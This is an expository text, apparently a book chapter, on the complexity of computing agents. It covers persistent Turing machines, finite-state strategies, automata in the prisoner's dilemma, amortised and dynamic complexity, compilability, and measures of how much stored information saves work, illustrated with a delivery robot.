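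Ginsberg noticed that the counting argument also applies to ordinary planning programs, since a computer running one is also a collection of gates. He answered that the world is predictable and people manage to figure out what to do, so a program might too. Most of the 2^(2ⁿ) plans are gibberish, and "brake if anything is ahead" takes very few gates. But the right action can depend on details that no designer of a table would think to include. Ginsberg imagines someone trying to stack blocks while a baby keeps moving them. The person could carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the right choice may depend on whose baby it is. He had no objection to storing plans for likely situations, as long as the robot could work out what to do in unlikely ones.

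An agent would read very few of the entries in such a table. In Hutter's example there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of input and output at each step but only 2³² steps in a lifetime, far too few for every possible input to occur. The worst case may well be among the entries the agent never reads. Hutter adds that the agent can't count on seeing the same input twice. If whole histories count as states, each state occurs at most once, because the history grows at every step. Remembering only what to do in exactly the same situation would therefore teach an agent nothing, so it has to rely on similarities between situations.

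### A famous refutation that saves two per cent

Even a major theoretical advance can make very little difference at the input sizes agents deal with. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers, then for each one searches for the other two by moving inward from both ends of the list, which takes about n² steps. For decades nobody could lower the exponent, and researchers hypothesized that nobody ever would. They used this hypothesis to explain why many other problems, especially in geometry, also seemed to have no faster algorithms.

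In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted the hypothesis with a method, discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude, that takes on the order of n^1.9992 steps. Ignoring constant factors, the method saves less than 2% of the work compared with n² steps for a billion numbers, and it would need a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers to be twice as fast. Constant factors could easily outweigh the saving for a billion numbers.

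By 11 October the exponent had fallen further, and Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, listed a computer-checked proof of 1.962. At that exponent, the method would be about 2.2 times as fast as the textbook one on a billion numbers, again ignoring constants. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) suggests a replacement conjecture that no algorithm beats n^1.5, "at least until AI" does.

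Alman and Vassilevska Williams consider the refutation a great success for their field because the speedup extends to other problems, which has little to do with the 2%. Researchers had built reductions between dozens of problems to show that they were all hard, and the same reductions now transfer the speedup between them. One problem that can now be solved faster is finding the shortest distance between every pair of points on a map. A delivery robot needs these distances before it can plan a round trip. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) have since presented a different method that takes about five pages to explain, and they argue that understanding now perhaps matters more than small improvements.

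The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an even more extreme case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm for deciding whether formulas built from three-term clauses can be satisfied. The "o(n)" means only that the exponent becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. OpenAI's version gives an explicit exponent, on the order of n × log log n / √(log n). An older randomised method takes about 1.308ⁿ steps. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, OpenAI's bound falls below the older method's only at around 10¹⁶⁷ variables. A different constant would change that figure enormously, but there is no reason yet to change the software of a robot that has to satisfy a few thousand constraints before it moves.

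## Memory carried from one input to the next

An agent that keeps a running summary of its history doesn't have to reread the whole history before each action. A textbook Turing machine can't carry such a summary from one input to the next, because each run starts with blank work tapes. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have defined machines that keep their memory between inputs, and have argued about whether these machines can do anything that ordinary Turing machines can't.

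### The persistent Turing machine

Dina Goldin's persistent Turing machine is an ordinary Turing machine with one change. It has an input tape, an output tape and a work tape, and it repeats the same cycle for as long as inputs arrive:

1. It reads an input string.
2. It computes in the usual way, but starts from whatever the work tape already contains.
3. It writes an output string and halts.
4. It keeps the work tape as it is for the next input.

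Goldin (2000), in *Persistent Turing Machines as a Model of Interactive Computation*, proposed the persistent Turing machine as a model of single-user databases and intelligent agents. Suppose a delivery robot receives the request "route to the depot" on Sunday, the message "the old bridge is closed" on Monday, and the same request again on Tuesday. Because it remembers the message, it gives a different route on Tuesday than on Sunday, so its behaviour is not a function from requests to routes.

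Each cycle is still a function, but one with two inputs and two outputs. Hempel and Kimmritz, in *Persistent Computations of Turing Machines*, make this precise. Let out(x, w) be the output when the machine runs on input x with work tape w, and let work(x, w) be what it leaves on the work tape. If w₀ is the empty tape and the inputs are x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, then

yᵢ = out(xᵢ, wᵢ) and wᵢ₊₁ = work(xᵢ, wᵢ),

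where yᵢ is the output of cycle i. If one cycle never halts, the machine never gets to the next input.

An "amnesic" machine goes through the same cycle but doesn't keep the contents of its work tape from one input to the next. *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004) proves that amnesic machines are less expressive than persistent ones. An amnesic robot, for example, would have to give the same route on Tuesday as on Sunday if it received the same request.

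### Machines that run for years and get upgrades

A persistent machine receives each input as a complete string, and its program never changes. A personal computer, by contrast, runs for years while people type and messages arrive, and its owner occasionally installs new software. In *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann designed a model for this case, the interactive Turing machine with advice.

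The machine has input and output ports and starts with empty tapes. At every step it reads one symbol from each input port, or a special empty symbol if nothing has arrived. It then writes a symbol to each output port and updates its tapes and internal state. The machine never halts, and later inputs may depend on earlier outputs.

Upgrades take the form of advice. At time t the machine may look up the advice string for any time up to t, which can describe new hardware, software or data. The string may depend only on the time, not on what the machine has been reading, and its length may grow at most polynomially with t. Without these limits, an upgrade could contain the answers to the machine's problems. Like ordinary advice, the strings need not be computable, since an owner's future purchases don't have to follow a computable rule.

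Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann show how uncomputable advice would solve a version of the halting problem, deciding whether a given program accepts its own code as input. For each length n, the advice is the code of a program N. Among all programs of length n that accept their own code, N takes the longest to do so. To test another program of length n, the machine runs it side by side with N, each on its own code. If N accepts first, the other program will never accept, because no program of that length accepts later than N. The test is simple, but no algorithm can find N for every length.

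According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every algorithm. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann propose an extended version, which says that interactive Turing machines with advice can describe every computation that involves interaction and unpredictable upgrades. They argue that this covers even the Internet, where computers join and leave the network.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) apply the idea to language models in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, arguing that a fixed model has the same power as a finite-state transducer, a machine with finitely many states that turns input strings into output strings. This equivalence is as uninformative in practice as the fact that a finite lookup table could pass the Turing test, because a model that reads up to a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can receive about 10^5,000,000 different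 texts.

A "lineage" of models, each of which takes over from the one before, has the same power as an interactive Turing machine with advice. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call this power "super-Turing". They mean only that interactive machines without advice cannot simulate lineages, because the sequence of models need not follow any computable rule. They don't mean that lineages can solve undecidable problems.

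### Whether interaction adds computing power

Peter Wegner made a stronger claim in 1997, that interaction is more powerful than algorithms. One of his examples was driving home from work. An algorithm that receives all its input at the start can't steer around a car that pulls out later. In a passage that van Leeuwen and Wiedermann quote, Wegner accepts that Turing machines express what algorithms do, but denies that "algorithms precisely capture what can be computed".

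Goldin and Wegner (1998) formalised the claim in *Persistence as a Form of Interaction*. They showed that persistent Turing machines are more expressive than ordinary ones, where expressiveness depends on the behaviour an observer can see. An observer of a persistent machine sees a stream of inputs and outputs in which early inputs can affect later outputs, whereas an ordinary machine's runs are independent of each other. The result is correct, but it concerns kinds of behaviour, not which mathematical functions a machine can compute.

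Prasse and Rittgen (1998) made this objection in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, pointing out that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one. Wegner and Eugene Eberbach later argued that interaction machines and two related formalisms overcome fundamental limits of Turing machines. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) disputed this argument in *Are there new models of computation*.

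Goldin's definition supports the critics. An ordinary Turing machine can compute both functions, out and work, so every cycle is an ordinary computation. An ordinary machine could also reproduce the robot's first thousand outputs if given a list of its first thousand inputs.

Any further power has to come from outside the machine. Hempel and Kimmritz report a theorem by Kosub that a persistent machine can compute any function, including uncomputable ones, if someone supplies the right sequence of inputs. For example, to get the output 7 for the input "b", the sender first transmits "a" seven times. The machine counts the repetitions and outputs the count when the input changes. If the counts encode the answers to the halting problem, the machine will print those answers, but only because the sender already had them. Hempel and Kimmritz prove that if the sequence of inputs is computable, persistent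 machines compute exactly the same functions as ordinary Turing machines.

*Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation* (2007) similarly observes that if an interacting algorithm could go beyond Turing machines, it could do so without interaction. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann don't disagree. They say nobody can use their model to solve a particular undecidable problem, because we can describe the upgrades only after they happen. A standard Turing machine can also reproduce any finite part of the machine's run. They add that nobody has found a finite physical device that could supply an unlimited amount of uncomputable information.

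So Wegner was right that a driver needs new input during the trip, but this doesn't mean that the driver computes anything uncomputable.

### Replacing the state with the history

One reason to question the need for persistent machines is that they compute nothing new. An agent's action at step k depends only on its program, its starting state and what has happened to it since, so we can describe the agent as a function from histories to actions without mentioning its internal state. We can find the action for a given history by starting the agent from empty memory and replaying that history. Conversely, any function from histories to actions describes an agent whose internal state is the whole history.

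This objection is correct about which behaviours are possible. What it hides is the cost. Suppose a robot has to report the total weight of its parcels each time it picks one up. If it rereads its history, the first report takes one read, the second takes two, and the thousandth takes 1,000. The total is

1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 reads.

A robot that stores the running total reads each weight once, so it needs only 1,000 reads. With a million parcels, the figures are about 500 billion and one million. The second robot also stores a single number instead of a growing list. (The next section covers savings from stored results in general.)

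For some tasks, no short summary of the past inputs is enough. If a customer may ask for the weight of any earlier parcel, the robot must end up in a different state for each possible list of weights, or it will answer some question wrongly. It therefore has to store as much information as the list contains, although it can still answer without rereading the list each time.

Replaying the history also works only if the history records everything that changed the agent's state. If a collision corrupts the robot's memory and no observation records the damage, the replay gives the action an undamaged robot would take.

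When a machine keeps a state, the input size n could also be defined as the length of the new input plus the length of the memory's contents. For example, a persistent machine might double the contents of its work tape each time it receives the one-symbol input "d". If the tape starts with one symbol, it holds more than a billion after 30 inputs. Each cycle takes time proportional to the length of the tape, so the machine runs in linear time if n includes its memory, but in exponential time if n is the length of the history. Including the memory in n therefore lets a machine increase its own time limit by filling its tape.

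### Effort compared with the environment's largest move

Giorgi Japaridze's computability logic avoids this problem by comparing the machine's effort only with what the environment has done. It treats a task as a game in which the machine and the environment exchange moves, each of which is a string of symbols. Let ℓ be the length of the longest move the environment has made so far, and let h be some function, such as h(ℓ) = ℓ². Japaridze sets three limits:

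- The machine runs in time h if it never takes more than h(ℓ) steps to make a move.
- It runs in space h if it never uses more than h(ℓ) cells of its work tape.
- It runs in amplitude h if it never makes a move longer than h(ℓ).

If the environment makes a single move and the machine answers it, ℓ is just the input size n, and the time and space limits are essentially the usual ones. Amplitude has a separate limit because an interacting machine can burden others with very long messages. The tape-doubling machine exceeds every possible space limit because its environment never sends more than one symbol at a time, so ℓ stays at 1 while the tape keeps growing.

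It makes sense to use the longest move rather than the latest one. Suppose a customer sends the robot a map of 10,000 symbols and later the message "bridge closed", which has 13. The robot may have to reconsider the whole map, and it has enough time because ℓ is still 10,000.

ℓ doesn't depend on how many moves there have been, which is a drawback for an agent that runs for years. A robot that receives a million messages of at most 100 symbols never has an ℓ above 100. If its memory limit depends only on ℓ, its memory has a fixed size, so it can't keep all the messages and eventually can't even count them. Japaridze applies the measures mainly to games with a limited number of moves, where this doesn't matter. A long-lived agent would need either a limit that also grows with the number of moves or a strategy that works with a fixed amount of memory.

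### How many states a strategy needs

The number of states an agent needs is itself a measure of how complex its strategy is. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, works out which behaviours are possible with finitely many states. Call two histories equivalent if the agent should act in the same way after both of them, whatever it observes next. A deterministic agent with finitely many states can carry out a behaviour exactly when

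1. it produces one action for each observation,
2. no action depends on later observations, and
3. the histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalent ones.

The smallest such agent has one state for each group. It only needs to remember which group its history belongs to.

The strategy "act on every third signal" requires a minimum of three states. After three signals the agent is back in its starting state, so its future actions depend only on the remainder when the number of signals received is divided by three. Histories with different remainders are not equivalent, because the next action comes after a different number of further signals.

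A small number of states can be enough for an input of any length. Suppose an agent reads a binary number one digit at a time and after each digit reports the remainder on division by k. If the old remainder is r and the new digit is b, the new remainder is (2r + b) mod k, so the agent needs only k states. But no finite number of states is enough for an agent that must act every time the total number of signals is a perfect square and at no other time, because the gaps between squares keep growing.

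The post also covers which specifications finite-state agents can meet. A specification lists the sequences of actions allowed after each sequence of observations. A set of agents weakly enforces it if, whenever at least one sequence of actions is allowed, at least one agent produces an allowed sequence. The set strongly enforces it if the agents between them produce every allowed sequence, and realizes it if they also produce no others.

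Suppose a rule allows a sequence of steps only if a heater is on for exactly half of them, rounded down. An agent with two states that alternates between off and on weakly enforces this rule. But there are 184,756 allowed sequences of 20 steps, and the number keeps growing quickly as sequences get longer. If the agents' observations are always the same, each agent produces only one sequence of a given length, so no finite set of agents can strongly enforce the rule. The alternating agent is enough for someone who only needs the heater to follow the rule.

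Another of the post's specifications requires the agent, after n observations, to have waited n − 1 times and then acted once. For each n some finite-state agent does this, so the set of all finite-state agents strongly enforces the specification. Yet no set of them realizes it. The post attributes this to the agents' finite memory, but unlimited memory wouldn't help. The agent must have acted at step 1 to satisfy the specification after one observation, but must have waited at step 1 to satisfy it after two, and it can't take back an action. So even strong enforcement doesn't guarantee that any single agent can satisfy a specification at every step.

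### Automata in the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have used the number of states to study how limited memory affects cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

If they play exactly 100 rounds, defecting in the last round is safe, since the other player has no chance to retaliate. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players with unlimited reasoning ability therefore defect throughout and get 100 points each, whereas they would have got 300 each if they had cooperated throughout.

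Now suppose that each player has to choose a finite automaton, whose current state determines its move. "Tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, which takes two states. The best reply to it is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 301 points. But this reply needs 100 states, because the automaton has to count the rounds. If it returned to an earlier state before the last round, it would repeat the same cooperative moves forever. An automaton with fewer than 100 states can defect in the last round only if it also defects earlier, and it then earns at most 299 points.

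So if both players use tit for tat, neither can gain by switching to another automaton with fewer than 100 states. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that cooperating in every round is an equilibrium whenever both players have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds. The limit on memory helps both players because it rules out the strategy that would undermine cooperation.

Ariel Rubinstein (1986) instead studied players who can use automata with any number of states but prefer fewer states if the payoff is the same. In this model the game has no last round. Tit for tat, which needs two states, is no longer stable. Against another tit-for-tat player, it never uses its retaliation state, so an automaton that always cooperates does just as well with one state. But once one player always cooperates, the other can profit by always defecting. A preference for fewer states can thus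 undermine cooperation, whereas a limit on their number can support it.

Counting states can make a simple strategy look complicated. Cooperating for 999,999 rounds and defecting in the millionth takes a million states, although a 20-bit counter can keep track of them and the program could fit on one line. Playing a fixed list of a million random moves takes about as many states, but no short program can produce the list. In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) therefore measures a policy by its algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program for it, and considers an environment easy if many simple policies do well there. This measure distinguishes the two strategies, but no algorithm can compute it exactly, so researchers have to estimate it, for example by compressing the programs.

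### Statistical complexity

Counting states gives a state the agent enters once a year the same weight as one it enters every minute. Statistical complexity takes the frequencies into account. It uses the same groups of equivalent histories, except that if the agent acts at random, equivalent histories must lead to the same probabilities of future actions. If the agent spends a fraction πᵢ of its time in state i, the statistical complexity of its strategy is the entropy of these fractions:

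C = −Σ πᵢ log₂ πᵢ.

If signals arrive regularly, an agent that acts on every third one spends a third of its time in each of its three states. Its strategy has a complexity of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A single agent would need two bits of ordinary memory to tell the three states apart, but many independent agents could average about 1.58 bits each if they compressed their states and stored them together.

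This measure depends on the environment, unlike the number of states. Suppose a robot repeats each signal one step late, so it has to remember whether the last signal was 0 or 1. If the signals arrive at random and both are equally common, this takes 1 bit. If only one signal in ten is a 1, it takes about 0.47 bits, although the robot still has two states. A designer needs to know the number of states to build enough memory for any environment, while the entropy is the average amount the robot has to remember in a particular environment.

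Neither figure includes the computation needed to choose an action. For example, an agent that answers a separate route-planning question at every step needs no memory of earlier questions, so it has one state and a statistical complexity of zero, even if each question is an instance of an NP-complete problem.

### Quantum memory can reverse the order

Which of two strategies is more complex can depend on whether the agent's memory is classical or quantum. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) compares two agents, Alice and Bob, that imitate particle detectors. Alice's detector is perfectly accurate but reports each result one step late, so she has to remember the last result. Bob's detector reports at once, but it misses some particles and is blind for one step after each detection, so he has to remember whether it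 is blind.

Suppose a particle arrives in 80% of steps, at random, and Bob's detector misses half of those that arrive when it isn't blind. Their formulas and encoding then give these values:

| Agent | Ordinary memory | Quantum memory |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Bob | 0.86 bits | 0.52 bits |

With ordinary memory Bob's strategy is the more complex one, and with quantum memory Alice's is.

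Bob can save memory because the detector's two states can lead to the same future. Whether or not the detector is blind, it may report nothing at this step and be ready at the next. Ordinary memory has to keep the two states completely distinct, but quantum memory can store them as overlapping states, which no measurement can always tell apart, and this lowers the entropy. Alice's two states must lead to different reports at the next step, so they can't overlap. Quantum memory also saves nothing for "act on every third signal", or for any other strategy in which the input and current state fully determine what happens next.

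At this arrival rate, the order reverses whenever Bob's detector misses between about 30% and 68% of particles. Kechrimparis and colleagues also find a reversal for an investor who uses a single strategy to react to news from two different markets. The market that requires the investor to remember more with ordinary memory requires less than the other with quantum memory.

The paper also gives a lower bound for both kinds of memory. An agent must store at least as much information as its past inputs and actions provide about its future actions, once the future inputs are known. Alice's strategy needs 0.72 bits, which equals this bound. Bob's strategy needs 0.86 bits in ordinary memory, which is more than the bound, so this figure partly reflects the kind of memory and not just the strategy.

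## Work done once and reused later

A robot can save work by keeping a running total of its parcels' weight, but worst-case complexity doesn't reflect that saving. Measuring it requires either counting work over a whole sequence of tasks or separating the work an agent does in advance from the work it does when a question arrives.

### Averaging over a sequence

Amortised cost is the total time taken by a sequence of operations divided by the number of operations. Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Computational Complexity*, illustrates it with a stack, a pile that changes only at the top. Suppose a robot starts with an empty pile of parcels, and at each stop it takes any number of parcels off the pile and then puts one on. Moving a parcel takes one unit of time. Each parcel is put on once and taken off at most once, so 1,000 stops take at most 2,000 units, or 2 units per stop. A single stop can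 take much longer. If the robot removes nothing until stop 1,000, that stop can take 1,000 units. Adding up the worst case for every stop gives 500,500 units, which is far too high because it counts the removal of the same parcels many times.

Tarjan proves such bounds with a potential Φ, a number that depends on the current state. If an operation takes time t and changes the potential from Φ to Φ′, its amortised time is

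t + Φ′ − Φ.

Let Φ be the number of parcels in the pile. A stop at which the robot removes k parcels takes k + 1 units of time and changes Φ by 1 − k, so its amortised time is always (k + 1) + (1 − k) = 2. Since Φ starts at zero and never becomes negative, the total actual time can't exceed the sum of the amortised times.

This bound holds for the worst possible sequence, without assuming which inputs are likely. But it doesn't guarantee that any single step will be quick, so it's of little use to a robot that has to brake within a tenth of a second. It also depends on many quick steps coming before each slow one. If an engineer keeps restoring the robot from a backup made when the pile held 999 parcels, every stop may take 1,000 units.

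### Keeping an answer up to date

An agent often faces the same question again after a small change, such as a road closing overnight. Sushant Patnaik and Neil Immerman introduced dynamic complexity in the 1990s to study how simple it can be to update the answer. In their model, a program may store extra tables alongside the data. After each insertion or deletion of one item, it updates every table with a fixed first-order formula, a statement built from "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". DynFO is the class of questions whose answers such a program can keep up to date.

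First-order formulas are a very weak kind of computation. They correspond to circuits with a fixed number of layers, regardless of the size of the data, so an update takes constant time with enough parallel hardware. No first-order formula can determine whether a list has an odd number of entries, but a program can keep track of this by storing one bit and flipping it at each insertion or deletion.

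Graph reachability is a more useful example. The question is which places a robot can get to from which others along one-way roads. A first-order formula can't answer this from the map alone, because it can only look a fixed distance along the roads. Now suppose the program stores a table R, where R(x, y) means that there is a route from x to y, and every place counts as reachable from itself. When a road opens from u to v, the update is

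new R(x, y) = R(x, y) or (R(x, u) and R(v, y)).

Closing a road is much harder, because R doesn't record whether there was another way round. Patnaik and Immerman conjectured that a program with suitable extra tables could handle closures too, and Datta, Kulkarni and colleagues proved it in *Reachability is in DynFO* (2015). They translate "is there a route from s to t?" into a question about the rank of a matrix, which is its number of linearly independent rows. Opening or closing one road changes only one entry of each matrix, and first-order formulas can keep the rank up to date after such a change.

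DynFO measures how simple each update is, not how many operations it takes. For 1,000 places, the table R has a million entries, and the matrices need further tables, so a single processor might find one route faster by searching the map again. The changes also have to be small, so the old tables are no longer enough if snow closes half the roads at once. According to *Dynamic complexity of Reachability* (2020), the best one can hope for with first-order updates is to handle changes whose size is at most a power of the logarithm of the graph's size.

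Updating a stored answer after each small change can't make an intractable problem easy. Suppose a program could keep track of whether a formula is satisfiable, taking polynomial time per added clause. It could then solve any formula in polynomial time by starting with an empty one and adding the clauses one at a time, so P would equal NP. The same argument works for any NP-hard problem whose instances can be built from a trivial one in polynomially many small steps.

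### Preparing for a question before it arrives

That argument assumes the program starts with nothing. An agent might instead spend years preparing and then have to answer quickly. The theory of compilability covers this case by splitting each instance into a part x that the agent knows in advance, such as a street map, and a part y that arrives later, such as today's deliveries.

Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2011), in *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, give the definition. A problem is compilable to polynomial time if there are

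- a function f that turns x and the length of y into a string of polynomial size, and
- a polynomial-time program that gets the right answer from that string and y.

Computing f can take any amount of time, but the size of its result is limited. *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking* (2010) explains why. If the preparation took only polynomial time, the agent could do it after the question arrived, so doing it in advance would gain nothing by the standards of complexity theory. If the result could be exponentially large, nobody could store it.

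Some intractable problems are compilable, meaning that they become tractable after some work is done once in advance and the result is stored. Suppose a robot has a rulebook about 1,000 yes-or-no facts and people ask it questions such as "do the rules imply that door 7 is locked?" Answering from the rules is intractable in general, but there are only 1,000 such questions, so the robot can store the answers in 1,000 bits. If people may ask about any logical combination of the facts, there are exponentially many questions and the table is too large. Cadoli and colleagues show that no polynomial-size data structure is likely to make these questions tractable.

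The delivery robot has the same difficulty in a town whose streets form a square grid, with k junctions on each side and one unit between neighboring junctions. Each morning the robot gets a list of n junctions and has to decide whether a round trip of at most n units can visit all of them. Alon Itai, Christos Papadimitriou and Jayme Szwarcfiter proved in 1982 that an equivalent problem is NP-complete. The robot knows the grid years in advance, but the only information the grid contains is the number k.

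Whatever the robot stores about the grid can therefore depend only on k. This makes it advice, the extra string from the first section that depends on an input's length but not its content. If a polynomial-size store let the robot answer every morning's question in polynomial time, this NP-complete problem would be in P/poly, and so would all of NP. By the Karp–Lipton theorem, the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.

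The proof of that theorem is short. The second level of the hierarchy contains questions of two forms:

- Is there a u such that every v passes some quick check together with u?
- For every u, is there a v such that u and v pass the check together?

If small circuits could decide satisfiability, they could also find satisfying assignments by fixing one variable at a time and testing whether a solution remains. A small circuit could find a suitable v for any u in the same way. So "for every u there is a v that passes the check" would be equivalent to "there is a small circuit that, for every u, outputs a v that passes the check". Questions that begin with "for every" could then be rewritten to begin with "there is", so the two forms would have the same power, and questions with longer alternations of "for every" and "there is" would reduce to them.

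Ruling out such a collapse is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The grid town result is for the worst case, so preparation may still help with ordinary customers, but it does show where to look for ways to save computation. All the difficulty in the grid town is in the list of stops, and *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011), a study of compact plans for Markov decision processes, notes that if the difficulty lies entirely in one part of an instance, preprocessing the other part doesn't reduce it.

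### Reusing an old plan

Liberatore's *The Complexity of Modified Instances* shows that having already solved a similar problem may not help an agent solve a new one. Suppose a robot's plan is a single action that achieves all its goals but requires a working master key, and the key breaks. The robot's remaining actions let it set each variable in a Boolean formula to true or false, once only, and mark the clauses that its choices satisfy. To reach its goals it must mark every clause, so it has a plan exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Replanning is therefore NP-complete even when the robot has its old plan and only one fact has changed.

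Saving a table of contingency plans would have helped the robot. Saving a different single plan wouldn't have, because the only plan without wasted actions was to use the key. If the world has 100 facts, there are 100 ways to change one of them and 4,950 ways to change two, so the robot could prepare 5,050 plans in advance and look up the right one. Such a table has polynomial size for any fixed limit on the number of changes.

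With no limit, the table would need an entry for every possible starting state. Liberatore proves that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-size store makes all later replanning easy in this case, even if it includes intermediate results from the first search.

### Least work and the value of a hint

Compilability separates problems that preparation can make easy from those it probably can't. It doesn't measure how much work a particular stored result saves a particular agent. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a set of measures for this.

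In Sunehag's framework, a system starts in an internal state r, receives a public description x of its task and may also receive an additional input p, such as a hint. An evaluator grades the output, and q is the grade the system has to reach. The least work at an input bound λ is

w(λ) = min { work of the run on p : |p| ≤ λ and the output reaches q }.

w(λ) is the work the system needs when it gets the most useful hint of the allowed length. If no hint of that length lets the system succeed, w(λ) is infinite. The work of finding the hint counts only if the system does it.

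The work-bounded complexity K(w) is the length of the shortest hint that lets the system succeed with at most w units of work.

Sunehag's example is a search for a secret string of n bits. The description x includes a program that accepts only the secret string. The system tries every n-bit string that starts with the hint, in numerical order, and each test counts as one unit of work. If the secret string is all ones, it comes last, so

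w(λ) = 2^(n − λ) for λ ≤ n.

With n = 20 and no hint, the system makes 1,048,576 tests. One bit of hint cuts this to 524,288, ten bits cut it to 1,024, and all twenty cut it to one. If the system can make only 1,000 tests, ten bits are too few and it needs 11, so K(1,000) = 11.

### Depth and grasp

A long enough hint can contain the whole answer, which would make every task look easy. Sunehag therefore defines depth as the least work when the hint can be only slightly longer than the shortest possible description of an answer. Let C be the length of the shortest program that produces an acceptable output from x on a fixed reference computer. With a margin of s extra symbols, the depth is

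d(s) = w(C + s).

This extends Charles Bennett's "logical depth" to systems that already have something in memory. In the search example, a short program can find the secret string by trying every possibility, so C stays below some constant c however large n is. If c + s is 200 bits and n is 1,000, the depth is at least 2⁸⁰⁰ tests.

Depth is different from algorithmic complexity. A table of the correct results for every chess position with a few pieces left has low complexity, because a short program can generate it from the rules of chess, but high depth, because that program has to do a great deal of work. A string of random bits has low depth despite its high complexity, because the shortest program for it just contains the string and prints it.

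A system's grasp is the set of grades it can reach with a given hint length and work budget. It describes what the system can achieve rather than how hard one achievement is. Suppose one chess engine needs 100 units of work to find a good move and 100,000 to find the best one, while another needs 1,000 and 10,000. With a budget of 500 units, only the first engine can find a good move, but with 50,000, only the second can find the best one. Neither engine's grasp dominates the other's, so which one is better depends on the budget.

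### A short rule in place of a long simulation

Sunehag calls a difference between two states work-reducing information if it lowers the least work for a task while everything else stays the same. The saving is

Δ = w₋(λ) − w₊(λ),

where w₊ is the least work with the stored component and w₋ is the least work without it. A chess engine's book of opening moves is an example. To measure its value, one removes the book and keeps the engine, the position, the required quality of play and the hint length fixed.

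A stored component needn't contain any past results. Sunehag gives the example of a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, and 1 + 1 counts as 0:

aᵢ(t + 1) = aᵢ(t) ⊕ aᵢ₊₁(t).

The task is to find the value of the leftmost cell after T steps, where T is a power of two. This value depends on T + 1 starting cells. For T = 4 and the starting row 1 0 1 1 0, the relevant part of the row becomes 1 1 0 1, then 0 1 1, then 1 0, and finally 1. Simulating this takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cell updates, or T(T + 1)/2 in general.

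A shortcut gives the same answer by adding the first and last cells of the original row: 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. To see why it works, start with the rule for one step, under which a cell adds the value one place to its right. Over two steps, it adds the cell one place away twice, which cancels out, and the cell two places away once. The same cancellation happens each time the number of steps doubles, so

a₀(T) = a₀(0) ⊕ a_T(0).

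For T = 1,024, the simulation takes 524,800 updates. The shortcut takes about a thousand steps, because the machine has to move along its tape from one end of the row to the other. The work therefore falls from order T² to order T. The shortcut's program has the same length for every T and works on rows that are new to the system.

The system needs a reason to trust the shortcut. If it checked each answer by simulation, the work would still be of order T². A proof like the one above makes these checks unnecessary, and the system needs the proof only once.

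This example reduces the work from one polynomial to a smaller one. The compilability results still apply to work-reducing information. If a polynomial-size component let the delivery robot answer every question about the grid town in polynomial time, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

### The work of getting ready

Discovering the shortcut is a separate task from using it. Sunehag measures such tasks by acquisition depth, which is the depth of producing a state that has a required capability. It depends on where the system starts. For example, adapting a language model that already knows English to a new task can take far less work than training one from nothing. (A later section covers the cost of finding a good design for an agent.)

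Suppose a depot has 20 workers and 20 roles, and each role suits exactly one worker. The manager can find out who suits a role only by trying workers in it. Trying them one after another takes up to 19 trials for the first role, 18 for the next and so on, or 190 in total. Sunehag proves that every deterministic method needs n(n − 1)/2 trials for some assignment of n workers, so the manager can't improve on 190 in the worst case. Once the manager knows who suits each role, filling any role takes a single action.

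Whether preparation is worthwhile depends on how often the agent uses the result. Let C₀ be the cost of preparing, Δ the saving per task and κ the upkeep per task. Over H tasks, preparation pays if

H(Δ − κ) > C₀.

Suppose a robot works in a town with 1,000 junctions, and finding the distances from one junction to all the others takes 10,000 operations. A round with 12 stops needs 12 such searches, or 120,000 operations. The robot could instead compute a table of all distances in advance, which takes 1,000 searches, or 10 million operations. It then only has to look up a few entries for each round. But roads change, and correcting the table takes 20,000 operations per round.

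The table saves 120,000 − 20,000 = 100,000 operations per round, so the robot breaks even after 100 rounds. These are the totals, in millions of operations:

| Rounds | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 11 |
| 100 | 12 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 30 |

Over 1,000 rounds, using the table takes an amortised 30,000 operations per round. The share due to preparation shrinks as the robot makes more rounds, but upkeep stays at 20,000. If roadworks raised upkeep to 110,000, the robot would need 1,000 rounds to make up for the preparation, and at 120,000 it never would. Fast methods for updating stored answers are therefore valuable even when computing the answers afresh is easy.

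The table also doesn't reduce the work of choosing the order of the robot's stops, which is the hard part of the job. With Bellman's method, choosing the order takes about five times as much work as the distance searches when there are 12 stops, and about 2,000 times as much when there are 20.

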